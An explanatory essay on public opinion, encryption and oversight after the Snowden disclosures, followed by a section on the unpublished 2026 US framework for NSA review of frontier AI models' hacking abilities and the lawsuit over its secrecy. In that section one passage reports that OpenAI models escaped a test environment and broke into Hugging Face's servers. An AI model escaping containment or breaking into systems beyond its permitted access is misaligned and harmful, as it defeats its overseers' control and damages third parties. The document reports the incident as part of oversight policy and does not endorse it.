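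The way the process works more readily supports his point about mathematics. The rules suit a product whose maker can receive a report and issue a repair. A method for breaking a widely used kind of encryption affects thousands of products, and their owners may need years to replace the encryption. Annual reviews would be a poor safeguard, because by the time the board learned that a rival had the same method, it would be too late for a quick repair.

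Soghoian did not claim to know whether the NSA had already found the weaknesses that the companies reported. He argued that if it had, earlier disclosure could have spared the world a rushed and expensive replacement of its encryption. He wanted people from outside the intelligence and national security agencies to take part in any decision to keep such a discovery secret. These outsiders would have to keep the secret too, so the public still could not judge the decision, but they would represent the people who would have to replace their encryption.

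## What changed in public opinion, online behaviour and company encryption

The stories about phone records and PRISM reached a much larger audience than the disputes over standards and software flaws, which mostly involved specialists. Pollsters began asking Americans about the stories within a day or so. Support for the programmes fell over the following months, but about half of Americans still had a favourable view of the NSA in 2015. Trust fell further abroad and among engineers. The most lasting change was in the encryption companies built into their products.

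### What Americans told pollsters

Pew Research Center's *Public Says Investigate Terrorism, Even If It Intrudes on Privacy* (2013) reports a poll of 1,004 adults taken with the Washington Post on 6–9 June. In the poll, 56 per cent called the tracking of millions of phone records an acceptable way to investigate terrorism, and 41 per cent called it unacceptable. Fewer people would let the government monitor everyone's email, with 45 per cent in favour and 52 per cent against. The margin of error was about four points.

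The question's wording probably increased support for the NSA, because it mentioned both court orders and terrorism. A week later, Pew Research Center (2013) and USA Today asked about the collection of phone and internet data "as part of anti-terrorism efforts", without mentioning courts, and 48% were in favour and 47% against. Because the questions differed, the two results don't show that support fell by eight points in a week.

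Party loyalty mattered a great deal. The table compares the first June poll with one from January 2006, when George W. Bush was president.

| Group | Called NSA surveillance acceptable, 2006 | Called it acceptable, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 75% | 52% |
| Democrats | 37% | 64% |
| Independents | 44% | 53% |

The 2006 question was about listening to terrorism suspects without court approval, and the 2013 question was about court-ordered collection of millions of people's records. Someone could consistently accept one and reject the other, but it is unlikely that so many Republicans and Democrats drew this distinction in opposite directions. Many were probably judging the president as well as the programme.

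Views of other security agencies still change with the presidency. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 51 per cent of Republicans viewed the Justice Department favourably in August 2025, up 18 points in a year, while Democrats' rating fell 27 points to 28 per cent. Opinion of the FBI moved similarly. The parties have moved closer on surveillance. According to PBS's *Democrats and Republicans are skeptical of U.S. espionage, says AP-NORC poll*, a 2023 survey found similar views in both parties, and Republicans had become much less willing than a decade earlier to sacrifice freedom in response to threats.

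Approval of the NSA's programmes fell from 50 per cent in July 2013 to 40 per cent in January 2014 in Pew's polls, as the disclosures continued. By January, 53 per cent disapproved. The July poll also found that 70 per cent of Americans thought the government used the data for purposes other than investigating terrorism, so at least a fifth of the public approved of the programmes while disbelieving the official account of them.

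The NSA fared better in polls than its programmes. Pew found that 54 per cent of Americans viewed the agency favourably in October 2013 and 51 per cent in January 2015. Pew Research Center's *Most View the CDC Favorably; VA's Image Slips* (2015) reported that people under 30 liked the agency more than people over 65 did. This is surprising, because in June 2013 younger adults had been much more likely to put privacy ahead of terrorism investigations. Pew had no comparable rating from before the leaks, so the agency's rating may have fallen just after them, but there was no general collapse of trust.

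Opinion of Snowden was just as mixed. In June 2013, 54 per cent of Americans told Pew that the government should prosecute him, but 49 per cent thought the leak served the public interest and 44 per cent thought it did harm. In July, Quinnipiac University asked whether he was a "whistle-blower" or a "traitor", and 55 per cent said whistle-blower while 34 per cent said traitor.

The damage was clearer abroad. Between 2013 and 2014, the share of people who told Pew that the US government respected Americans' personal freedoms fell from 81 to 58 per cent in Germany and from 76 to 51 per cent in Brazil. Germans' overall opinion of the United States hardly changed, so their loss of confidence seems to have been specific to this issue.

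### Whether people avoided sensitive subjects

Lawyers call it a chilling effect when fear of the authorities stops people from doing something legal. The worry here was that people would stop reading about terrorism in case the NSA was watching.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied whether the disclosures changed what people searched for on Google. Tucker described the study in a letter published by Wittes (2014) as *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*. They asked people to rate 282 search terms by how likely each was to get them into trouble with the government or embarrass them in front of a friend, then compared search traffic before and after June 2013 in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. American searches for the terms most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by about five per cent. In another version of the paper the fall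 is roughly ten per cent, so the estimate depends on how the terms and countries are grouped.

Google's public data also limit what the study can establish. Google reports each term as a share of all searches, based on a sample, so a term's score can fall because people search more for other things. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words a wild exaggeration. It described a small but definite fall in searches for words that might interest the government, while overall search volume kept increasing.

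*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) used page-view counts from the English Wikipedia. Penney took the Department of Homeland Security's list of terrorism-related keywords and found 48 matching articles, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Readers viewed them 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014. To check that the subjects were sensitive, he had 415 internet users rate them. Asked how likely they would be to avoid a topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online, they gave an average of 2.62 on a scale of one to five, which indicates only moderate concern.

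Average monthly views fell from about 2.78 million before June 2013 to 2.25 million afterwards, or 19 per cent. To separate a sudden change from a gradual trend, Penney fitted an equation of this form:

*views = a + b × (month) + c × (1 after the leak, 0 before) + d × (months since the leak)*

Here *b* is the monthly growth in views before the leak, *c* is the immediate change in views, and *d* is the change in growth afterwards. With all 48 articles included, views dropped immediately by 995,085, about a third of the May total, and the change in growth was not statistically significant.

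Penney then removed the article on Hamas, because two wars in Gaza had sharply increased its traffic. The immediate drop shrank to 24 per cent, but growth of 41,421 views a month turned into a decline of 26,092 a month. Removing the article was reasonable, since one of the wars fell near the end of the period and could have hidden a decline, but the evidence for a lasting effect depends on that choice.

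Views of the whole English Wikipedia also dropped by 15 per cent in June 2013. Penney subtracted this from the fall in the terrorism articles and attributed the remaining ten points or so to surveillance. He added that overall traffic then resumed its growth, while traffic to the terrorism articles kept declining. However, his total for the whole encyclopedia included views on mobile phones, and his counts for the terrorism articles did not. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), which praised his care with the statistics, pointed out that readers were moving from desktop computers to phones. Some of the apparent decline may have come from people reading the same articles on their phones.

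The study became evidence in a lawsuit by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, against the NSA. The Justice Department hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to examine it. In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), he objected that 35 of the 48 articles had reached their peak before May 2013, so the leak could not have started their decline. Total views without the Hamas article peaked in April, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing. When he moved the break in Penney's equation to April or May, he also got a significant result. He noted that six of the 15 months after the leak were summer months, when traffic is lower, compared with three of the 17 months before it.

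In *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2019), Penney answered that his theory required a drop in June, not a peak in May. He compared models with breaks in March, April, May and June, and June fitted best in 46 of 48 tests, even when he excluded two articles that had attracted unusual traffic after the bombing. Salzberg had found that views recovered by 2015–2018, but Penney pointed out that those later figures included mobile readers. In *Second Salzberg Declaration* (2019), Salzberg restated his objections.

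Penney's tests are good evidence that something changed around June, but they don't show what caused the change. He emphasized that traffic to the four most sensitive articles rose until June and then fell. These articles covered improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate, and people had just been reading about home-made bombs in Boston. Traffic to such articles would probably have fallen that summer even without Snowden's disclosures. A short-lived chilling effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain and the evidence for a permanent one is weak.

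A federal appeals court eventually dismissed the case. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Appeals Court Dismisses Challenge to NSA Internet Surveillance*, the judges accepted that Wikimedia had public evidence of surveillance but held that continuing the case would expose state secrets.

Few people took active steps to protect themselves. Preibusch (2015), in *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, followed American web users from May 2013 to January 2014, mainly through data from Microsoft's search engine and browser. In the week after the PRISM story, the share of users searching for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points. On the day Prince George was born in July 2013, the share searching for the royal baby rose by 1.5 points. Use of Tor, a system that hides what its users do online, grew by up to ten per cent, or at most 15,000 people, for three weeks.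 Preibusch concluded that interest faded quickly even though news coverage continued.

This does not contradict Penney, because avoiding an article takes no effort, while Tor takes some skill to install and slows down browsing. People may also have felt that they could do little against the NSA. In a Pew survey taken around the end of 2014, 34 per cent of those who had heard of the programmes said they had taken at least one step to hide information from the government. But these steps included changing social media privacy settings, which does not stop an agency from copying traffic off a cable.

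### Encryption by default

Engineers could protect users who took no steps to protect themselves. In May 2014 the IETF, which maintains the internet's technical standards, published RFC 7258, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*, by Stephen Farrell and Hannes Tschofenig. It defines pervasive monitoring as very large-scale, indiscriminate collection of content, metadata or encryption keys. It uses "attack" in the technical sense of something that defeats what the communicating parties intend, regardless of who does it or why, so the term applies equally to the NSA, a criminal gang and an advertising company. Protocol designers must be ready to explain how they have considered monitoring, but the document does not require every protocol to use encryption.

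The policy influenced TLS 1.3, which the IETF published in 2018. Under an older option, an agency that had recorded years of traffic could decrypt all of it by stealing the server's long-term key. TLS 1.3 removed that option, so each connection has a temporary key that the two computers can delete. In 2016 a group representing American banks asked the engineers to keep the option because banks used it to inspect traffic inside their own networks, but the engineers refused.

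Encrypted browsing also became normal. According to Mozilla's Firefox data, a little over a quarter of page loads were encrypted in early 2014, about half in early 2017 and more than 80 per cent by 2020. Google sped up its work to encrypt traffic between its data centres in 2013, and Yahoo followed in 2014. This encryption directly countered the MUSCULAR cable taps. It did not affect PRISM, because the government can still order a company to hand over customers' messages that the company can read.

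Snowden's disclosures were only one cause of this growth. Gmail had encrypted connections by default since 2010, and two Mozilla employees had begun work in 2012 on what became Let's Encrypt, a service that has given websites free security certificates since 2015. Google favoured encrypted sites in its search results from 2014, and its browser later labelled unencrypted sites "not secure". Encryption also protected people from criminals on public wireless networks, so companies had reason to adopt it even without the disclosures. The disclosures gave their engineers a strong argument for doing so sooner.

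Messages and phones needed a different kind of protection, because the company itself could often read them. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys. Apple had used it for iMessage since 2011, and WhatsApp finished rolling it out to about a billion users in April 2016. In September 2014, Apple announced that it could no longer extract most data from a locked iPhone running its newest software. Google promised default encryption for Android phones the same month, but postponed the requirement because encryption made older phones too slow.

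### Apple and the FBI

The change soon brought Apple into conflict with the police. In December 2015 a married couple murdered 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a shoot-out. The FBI recovered an iPhone that the husband's employer, the county, had given him, but could not safely guess the passcode because the phone might erase its data after ten wrong attempts.

On 16 February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would switch off the iPhone's automatic erasure, remove the delays between guesses and let the FBI enter passcodes from a computer. The phone's chip needed about 80 milliseconds to test each passcode, so a computer could have tried all 10,000 four-digit combinations in about 13 minutes. Only Apple could supply the software because iPhones accept only system software that Apple has digitally signed.

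The FBI had a much better claim to this phone's data than the NSA had to everyone's phone records. It had a warrant for one phone, the user was dead, and the county that owned the phone had consented. The Justice Department accused Apple of protecting its marketing strategy. Apple replied that once it had built the tool, other prosecutors and foreign governments would demand it too, and that an eighteenth-century law on court orders did not let a judge make a company weaken its product. A judge in Brooklyn accepted a similar legal argument in another case on 29 February.

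In a Pew poll that February, 51 per cent wanted Apple to help the FBI unlock the phone and 38 per cent did not. The courts never settled whether Apple had to help, because the FBI withdrew its case in March after paying an outside firm to break in. The FBI then said it could not submit the method to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process because it had not bought the technical details. Apple was not forced to weaken its software, but it could not repair the flaw without being told what it was.

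### Predicted and observed losses in foreign sales

Apple and its competitors also had a commercial reason to resist, since many of their customers lived abroad. In August 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that American cloud computing companies could lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion over three years. The foundation assumed that foreign rivals would take 10 or 20 per cent of the American companies' business abroad. An analyst at the research firm Forrester suggested that the loss could reach $180 billion if American customers also moved their data and similar suspicions hurt providers in other countries.

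Some American companies lost foreign business after the disclosures. In December 2013, Brazil chose Swedish fighter jets over Boeing's for a contract worth about $4.5 billion. A Brazilian official told Reuters that the NSA had ruined the American bid. The German government dropped Verizon as a network supplier in 2014. Cisco's orders fell sharply in several large emerging markets in late 2013, although its executives also pointed to weak economies.

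But the cloud business grew quickly. Amazon's cloud revenue rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. Synergy Research Group, a market analyst, found that European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022. Forrester had already lowered its estimate of the losses in 2015. American companies might have grown even faster without the leaks, and nobody can measure any sales they lost, but the predicted move to foreign providers did not happen. Customers who distrusted the NSA often still preferred American services because they were cheaper or better, and two European court rulings against data transfers did not change that.

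### Outrage and reform in Germany

Public anger was probably greatest in Germany, where many people remembered the East German secret police. In October 2013 Chancellor Angela Merkel learned that the NSA had apparently monitored her mobile phone and said that spying among friends was unacceptable. A poll for the broadcaster ARD the next month found that 60 per cent of Germans considered Snowden a hero. Merkel's government sought a "no-spy" agreement with the United States but never got one. Parliament opened an inquiry in 2014.

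The inquiry soon turned to Germany's own foreign intelligence service, the BND. In 2015 it emerged that the BND had been searching traffic on the NSA's behalf, using terms the NSA supplied, some of which targeted European officials and companies. The BND also collected foreigners' communications for itself, with little basis in statute.

In October 2016 the German parliament responded with a law that expressly allowed the BND to intercept foreigners' communications from inside Germany, including at the large internet exchange in Frankfurt. The law banned industrial espionage, restricted the surveillance of EU institutions and citizens, and created a small panel of judges and a prosecutor to oversee the interception. But it gave legal authority to most of the existing practice, which continued.

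In *Outrage without Consequences?* (2017), Stefan Steiger, Wolf Schünemann and Katharina Dimmroth analysed 287 documents from parliament, ministries and agencies over the two years after the leaks, and compared what politicians said with what the government did. Intelligence cooperation with the United States largely continued despite the criticism. Because the documents covered official debate, the study is better evidence about politicians than about the public.

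This is partly because German politicians risked little by expressing outrage at the Americans, whereas ending the cooperation would have deprived the BND of intelligence it relied on. Protest forced the government to act, but the governing parties wrote the law and wanted to keep the BND's powers, and the foreigners whose communications it could intercept had no vote.

Reporters Without Borders and several foreign journalists challenged Germany's 2016 surveillance law in court. Because the law had made the surveillance power public, they didn't have to prove a secret practice. In May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the German constitution protects the privacy of foreigners' communications abroad. Parliament passed a new law in 2021 with a stronger oversight council that includes judges and must approve much of the surveillance in advance. The new law still allows bulk interception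 of up to 30 per cent of the capacity of the world's telecommunications networks. The title of the 2017 study was right about the first few years, but protest and litigation together eventually produced tighter controls.

### The agencies' claim of lost intelligence

Intelligence officials thought the debate was not worth the damage to their work. Andrew Parker, the head of MI5, said in October 2013 that exposing GCHQ's methods handed the advantage to terrorists. James Clapper told the Senate in January 2014 that the leak was the most damaging theft of intelligence in American history. Officials said that terrorist groups had discussed the stories and changed how they communicated, and that the agencies had lost track of some of them.

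The US government published little evidence of the harm it said the disclosures had done. In 2014 the Guardian obtained parts of a Defense Intelligence Agency assessment that called the leak of knowledge about American capabilities "staggering", but the government had removed the details. The House intelligence committee reported in 2016 that Snowden had taken 1.5 million documents, most of them unrelated to anyone's privacy, and had done tremendous damage. The public version of its report left out most of the examples. The number of documents taken is a poor measure of harm, since journalists published only a small fraction of them and there is no public proof that Russia or China obtained the rest.

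In 2014, two companies used public sources to study how the leaks had affected terrorists, and they reached different conclusions. Recorded Future found that groups linked to Al Qaeda had released several new encryption programs within months of the leaks. Flashpoint found that jihadists had been using and recommending encryption for years, and saw no significant change in their methods after June 2013. Both could be right, because the release of new programs doesn't show that many people used them. Neither company could tell from public sources which communications the NSA could no longer intercept.

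The lack of published proof is not a good reason to dismiss the officials' claims, since an agency that named a target it had lost would help that target. But the claim that bulk phone records had stopped attacks also rested on secret evidence, and PCLOB's examination did not support it. Michael Rogers, who took over the NSA in 2014, was more measured. He told the New York Times that June that some terrorist groups had changed their behaviour because of the leaks, but that he was not saying the sky was falling.

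Clapper made a more specific claim in April 2016, when he said that Snowden had sped up the spread of commercial encryption by about seven years, according to the NSA's projections. The agency has not published the projections, and encrypted browsing also grew for several other reasons. Clapper considered the shift to encryption a loss, although RFC 7258 had called for it.

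## The unpublished United States framework for testing frontier AI models

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the NSA to decide which AI models are so good at hacking that the government should examine them before release. The rules for these examinations apply to frontier models, the most capable ones, which companies submit voluntarily. The White House finished the rules by its 1 August deadline but has not published them. Outsiders know about them from Trump's order, from unnamed officials and company staff who talked to reporters, and from a lawsuit that has produced almost no readable documents.

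### From published tests to a classified benchmark

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its Biden-era testing centre, the AI Safety Institute, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of NIST and tests models under agreements with their developers, and it extended these agreements to more companies in May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). It also published some results, including two evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

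By then the government was worried about hacking. Anthropic had withheld the first version of its Mythos model from the public because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws. In June, Senator Mark Warner said that the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours (Defense One, 2026). This is a second-hand account of a secret test, but if it is even roughly right, it helps explain why the White House turned to the NSA, the agency that protects those systems.

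On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers and to develop a classified process for testing how well a model can hack, with a threshold above which the model counts as a "covered frontier model".

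Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is above the threshold. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets the model. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", who receive the model early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. These provisions do not authorize a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. According to The Next Web, an earlier plan would have required a 90-day review.

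Under the order, the NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. On a narrow reading, this phrase covers only where to set the threshold. Defense One and the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, read it as also covering the verdict on each model. The order classifies the tests but does not specify whether the framework should be public.

A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, cited that story in a letter to two White House officials about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise but asked the officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open results helped independent researchers, and that the DeepSeek evaluations had helped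 American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. The White House has not released any such order, so the evidence that one exists comes from press reports. But the centre did stop publishing, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

### The export controls of June

Ten days after the order, the government showed that it could also stop a release without relying on anyone's cooperation. On 12 June the Commerce Department's export control bureau sent Anthropic a directive about two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within 90 minutes the public worldwide had lost access to both, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the lawsuit over the framework. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, wrote that nobody had previously used this legal authority to control access to an AI model.

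Officials first restored access to Mythos 5 for a limited group of trusted partners, without naming them or explaining the choice. They lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Even parts of the NSA lost access for a time. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its newest models to partners the government had vetted. Protect Democracy makes that claim "on information and belief", meaning it thinks the claim is true but does not yet have proof.

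### What reporters learned about the framework

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete, but added that just because things were unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these companies and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing on 4 August. Both reports can be right if the companies had seen only the draft. At the briefing, officials presented the final text but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), so even the companies that attended had to work largely from memory.

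The fullest account of the framework's contents is Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which relies on several people briefed on the meetings. By their account, a covered model is closed, meaning its developer does not let others download and modify it. It also has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either criterion. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees may use them and detailed logs of who does. Officials from several parts of the administration share the work, and they encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

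Leaving out downloadable models creates a gap, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it. The administration was already thinking of including them, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

The final text also had no procedure for telling the public about incidents that models cause before their release. One such incident had occurred shortly before, in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report on the attack, and the evaluators METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts from the agents involved. Protect Democracy cited the case as a contrast in its complaint. The public had two detailed explanations within about six weeks, but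 independent evaluators could not find out whether the government's review tests for this kind of failure.

Later in August, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* pointed out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system or receiving it to test classified networks. Kosiba did not name any companies or say whether the agency had received an unreleased model.

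The New York Times had reported that the NSA was already using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the executive order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The NSA, which judges how dangerous a model's hacking skills are, therefore also wants to use those skills.

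The order also required the Treasury, in consultation with the NSA, to set up a clearinghouse, later named GOLD EAGLE, where government and industry coordinate finding and repairing software flaws. But the order does not specify what happens to a flaw that a model discovers during NSA testing. The agency could pass it to the clearinghouse for repair, or submit it to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process and argue for keeping it secret.

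### The records lawsuit

On 7 August Protect Democracy asked four agencies for documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The first item in its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) is the complete text of the framework. The group also asked who was taking part, on what terms and under what legal authority, but it did not request the classified tests or thresholds. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy in the White House, replied that it would need more than 20 days because it had few resources for the search. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), filed a motion for a preliminary injunction the same day.

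The government's first response came quickly. By mid-September the White House science office had handed over 132 pages with nearly all of the text redacted. The AI researcher Gary Marcus posted images of the pages. Marcus (2026) remarked in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed little except that two senior technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

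On 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners and the legal authority for both programmes. On 30 October the government withheld everything it had found, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Along with its refusal it sent a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record so that the other side can contest the decision. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) sets out what was on the list:

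| Withheld records | Date | Pages | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security, protection under another statute, privilege |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May 2026 | 7 | Privilege |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | National security, protection under another statute, confidential business information |

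The messages listed in the index name partners whom the government had cleared to use a covered model before its release. They begin more than a month before the framework was finished and continue for weeks afterwards. In August Defense One could not establish that the programme was fully operating, but the index officially confirms that the government was approving early users.

The national security claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark of 3 August. That exemption protects only properly classified information, and the official had called the framework unclassified. The official may have spoken loosely, or the government may have classified the text later. Some passages may also refer to the secret tests, but the government could normally have released the rest. In its letter, it claimed that it could not reasonably separate any part of the 60 pages for release, and that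 disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

The claim of privilege has a similar difficulty. One form of privilege protects the advice and drafts that lead up to a decision, but the White House had called this document finished. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who had filed his own request, argued in August that the agencies carrying out the order had no executive privilege to invoke. But the government also relied on the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims by 6 November.

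The government pointed to the draft order of 24 May for the legal authority but withheld the draft as privileged. The draft includes discussions with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The index listed no record of the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

### The civilian centre and the rejected models

By November the Commerce Department's testing centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but no permanent director. The government had hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

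*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November carried by ABC News, added that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former officials who declined to be named. Critics feared that the White House could change or tone down findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and commissioned a report on AI risks.

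A more serious report followed on 6 December, when VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He added that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slowed them, which he likened to a secret regulatory regime. He did not name the models or explain what happened to them. Those pulled back may include Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whose suspension was already public.

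Rejecting models would be new and hard to reconcile with an order that disclaims any power to license. VandeHei's report fits two explanations. A developer may have voluntarily agreed to hold a model back after the NSA raised a concern, or officials may have mentioned export controls, which would have left the developer much less choice.

### Criteria, participants, results and appeals

The NSA's tests are secret, and so is the threshold a model must reach on them to count as covered. The framework's own definition would not help much either if it leaves "state of the art" as vague as Axios's sources described. A small developer cannot work out whether its model is covered without asking the government.

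The participants are also unknown. Companies that attended the August briefing did not necessarily submit a model afterwards. The trusted partners' names are in the withheld messages, and nobody has announced how the government chose them or whether foreign governments qualify. The choice of partners matters commercially because a bank with early access to a powerful model can find and fix its own security weaknesses before its competitors can fix theirs.

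Under the order, agencies must share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A declaration that Protect Democracy (2026) filed with the court quotes a critic who expected companies to learn their own models' scores and the public to learn nothing. Even the people who built a model might not learn its scores if they lacked security clearances. CAISSI's silence makes this worse, because researchers have no government findings to compare with a company's claims about its own product.

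A company that disagrees with the NSA has no public way to appeal. Like most executive orders, this one creates no rights enforceable against the government. A developer may decline to take part, but a hospital or software firm that the government rejects as a trusted partner may never learn why. Protect Democracy added in its complaint that courts cannot review decisions they cannot identify.

### The reasons for secrecy and the objections

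Defenders of the government's decision to withhold the framework cited national security and said the document was still changing, according to The Daily Signal. In court, the government added that it had drawn the trusted partners from confidential customer lists, which companies had submitted for national security purposes.

There is a good case for keeping the tests secret. As Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) pointed out, detailed tests of hacking ability could help criminals measure and improve their own systems. A developer could also adjust a model to score just below a published threshold. The customer lists deserve some protection too, since attackers could use them to learn which organizations had the model, and competitors could learn who was buying it.

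These reasons do not easily justify keeping the procedure secret. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that there might be grounds to classify the tests but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". The government could publish the steps of a review, each side's duties and the kinds of organization that qualify as partners without revealing any test questions or customers. The argument that the document is still changing is even weaker, because NIST routinely publishes draft standards and revises them after public comment.

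Objections came from both parties, and both from people who wanted more government testing and from people who wanted less. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, called the decision not to publish disappointing. Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called it "baffling", according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter asking Trump to release the text. The letter began by thanking the administration for its work on safe AI, and Semafor counted more than two dozen signatories from the left and the right.

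Companies' interests depended on whether they were part of the process. The largest developers had commented on the draft and attended the briefing. OpenAI had also urged policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support, so its cooperation with the White House did not mean that it wanted the civilian centre to weaken. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported smaller developers' complaints that the participating companies would get a head start. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) added that American allies outside the process would also have to guess how it worked.

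Protect Democracy's deeper worry was that officials could use hidden criteria to reward or punish companies. The administration's dispute with Anthropic gives this worry some basis. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to relax limits on military uses of its models, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of that action. There is no public evidence of favouritism in the model reviews, but while the criteria are hidden, it would be hard for a rejected company to prove favouritism or for a fair official to disprove it.

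In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argued that the NSA has nobody to catch its mistakes because it both sets the standard and decides who meets it. Her two proposals would keep the tests classified. Under the first, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, and cleared agencies would make the final decision. Under the second, NIST would consult the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what those partners do.

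Liu chose these research centres because they already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and do not depend on AI companies for money. But they depend on the government, and she noted that they already work with the agencies in charge of the tests. They might well catch a technical error, but they would be less likely to oppose a powerful sponsor in public, and their findings could remain secret. Publishing the criteria for partners would help outsiders more, because a rejected hospital could at least check whether it met them.

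### Compared with the earlier secret programmes

A model review gives officials access to a company's product, and nobody alleges that the framework involves the mass collection of personal data such as phone records. Privacy could still suffer if the NSA used a model to search communications it had already collected. In May, officials said the agency's new contract with Anthropic would bar use of the model on Americans' data, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The contract is classified, so the public cannot verify this.

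The public also learned much more about the framework, and much sooner, than it had about the phone records programme, which was revealed only by a leak. The White House published Executive Order 14409 within days and announced the framework as soon as it was ready, so critics could write letters and sue without waiting for a leak. In this respect the framework is closer to Section 702, under which the public can read the law but not much of what the agencies do with it.

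The framework treats companies differently from the two programmes. Verizon had to obey the FISA Court's order and keep it secret, while an AI developer can refuse to submit a model. That freedom is less secure than it appears, because every developer saw from the June directive how quickly the government could stop Anthropic from serving its customers. Companies that adopted Dual EC also chose to do so, but under pressure from government purchasing and certification rules.

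When the government compelled companies to hand over data, a court had some oversight. A company could contest a Section 702 directive before the FISA Court, which also had to keep renewing the phone records orders. No court is known to supervise the model reviews. The government has also kept its legal reasoning for them from the public, as it did with its interpretation of Section 215. It needs little authority to examine a model that a company offers voluntarily, but the missing explanation matters much more if the government has rejected models against their developers' wishes.

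The closest parallel is the NSA's Commercial Solutions Center, whose security reviews also helped the agency's hackers find companies that would accept weaknesses in their products. AI developers now give the government access, ahead of most defenders, to systems that can break into computers. The executive order calls for confidentiality and limits on use during the review, and the framework reportedly requires access logs. Outsiders cannot check whether those limits prevent the NSA from using a model against foreign networks or keeping secret any flaws it finds.

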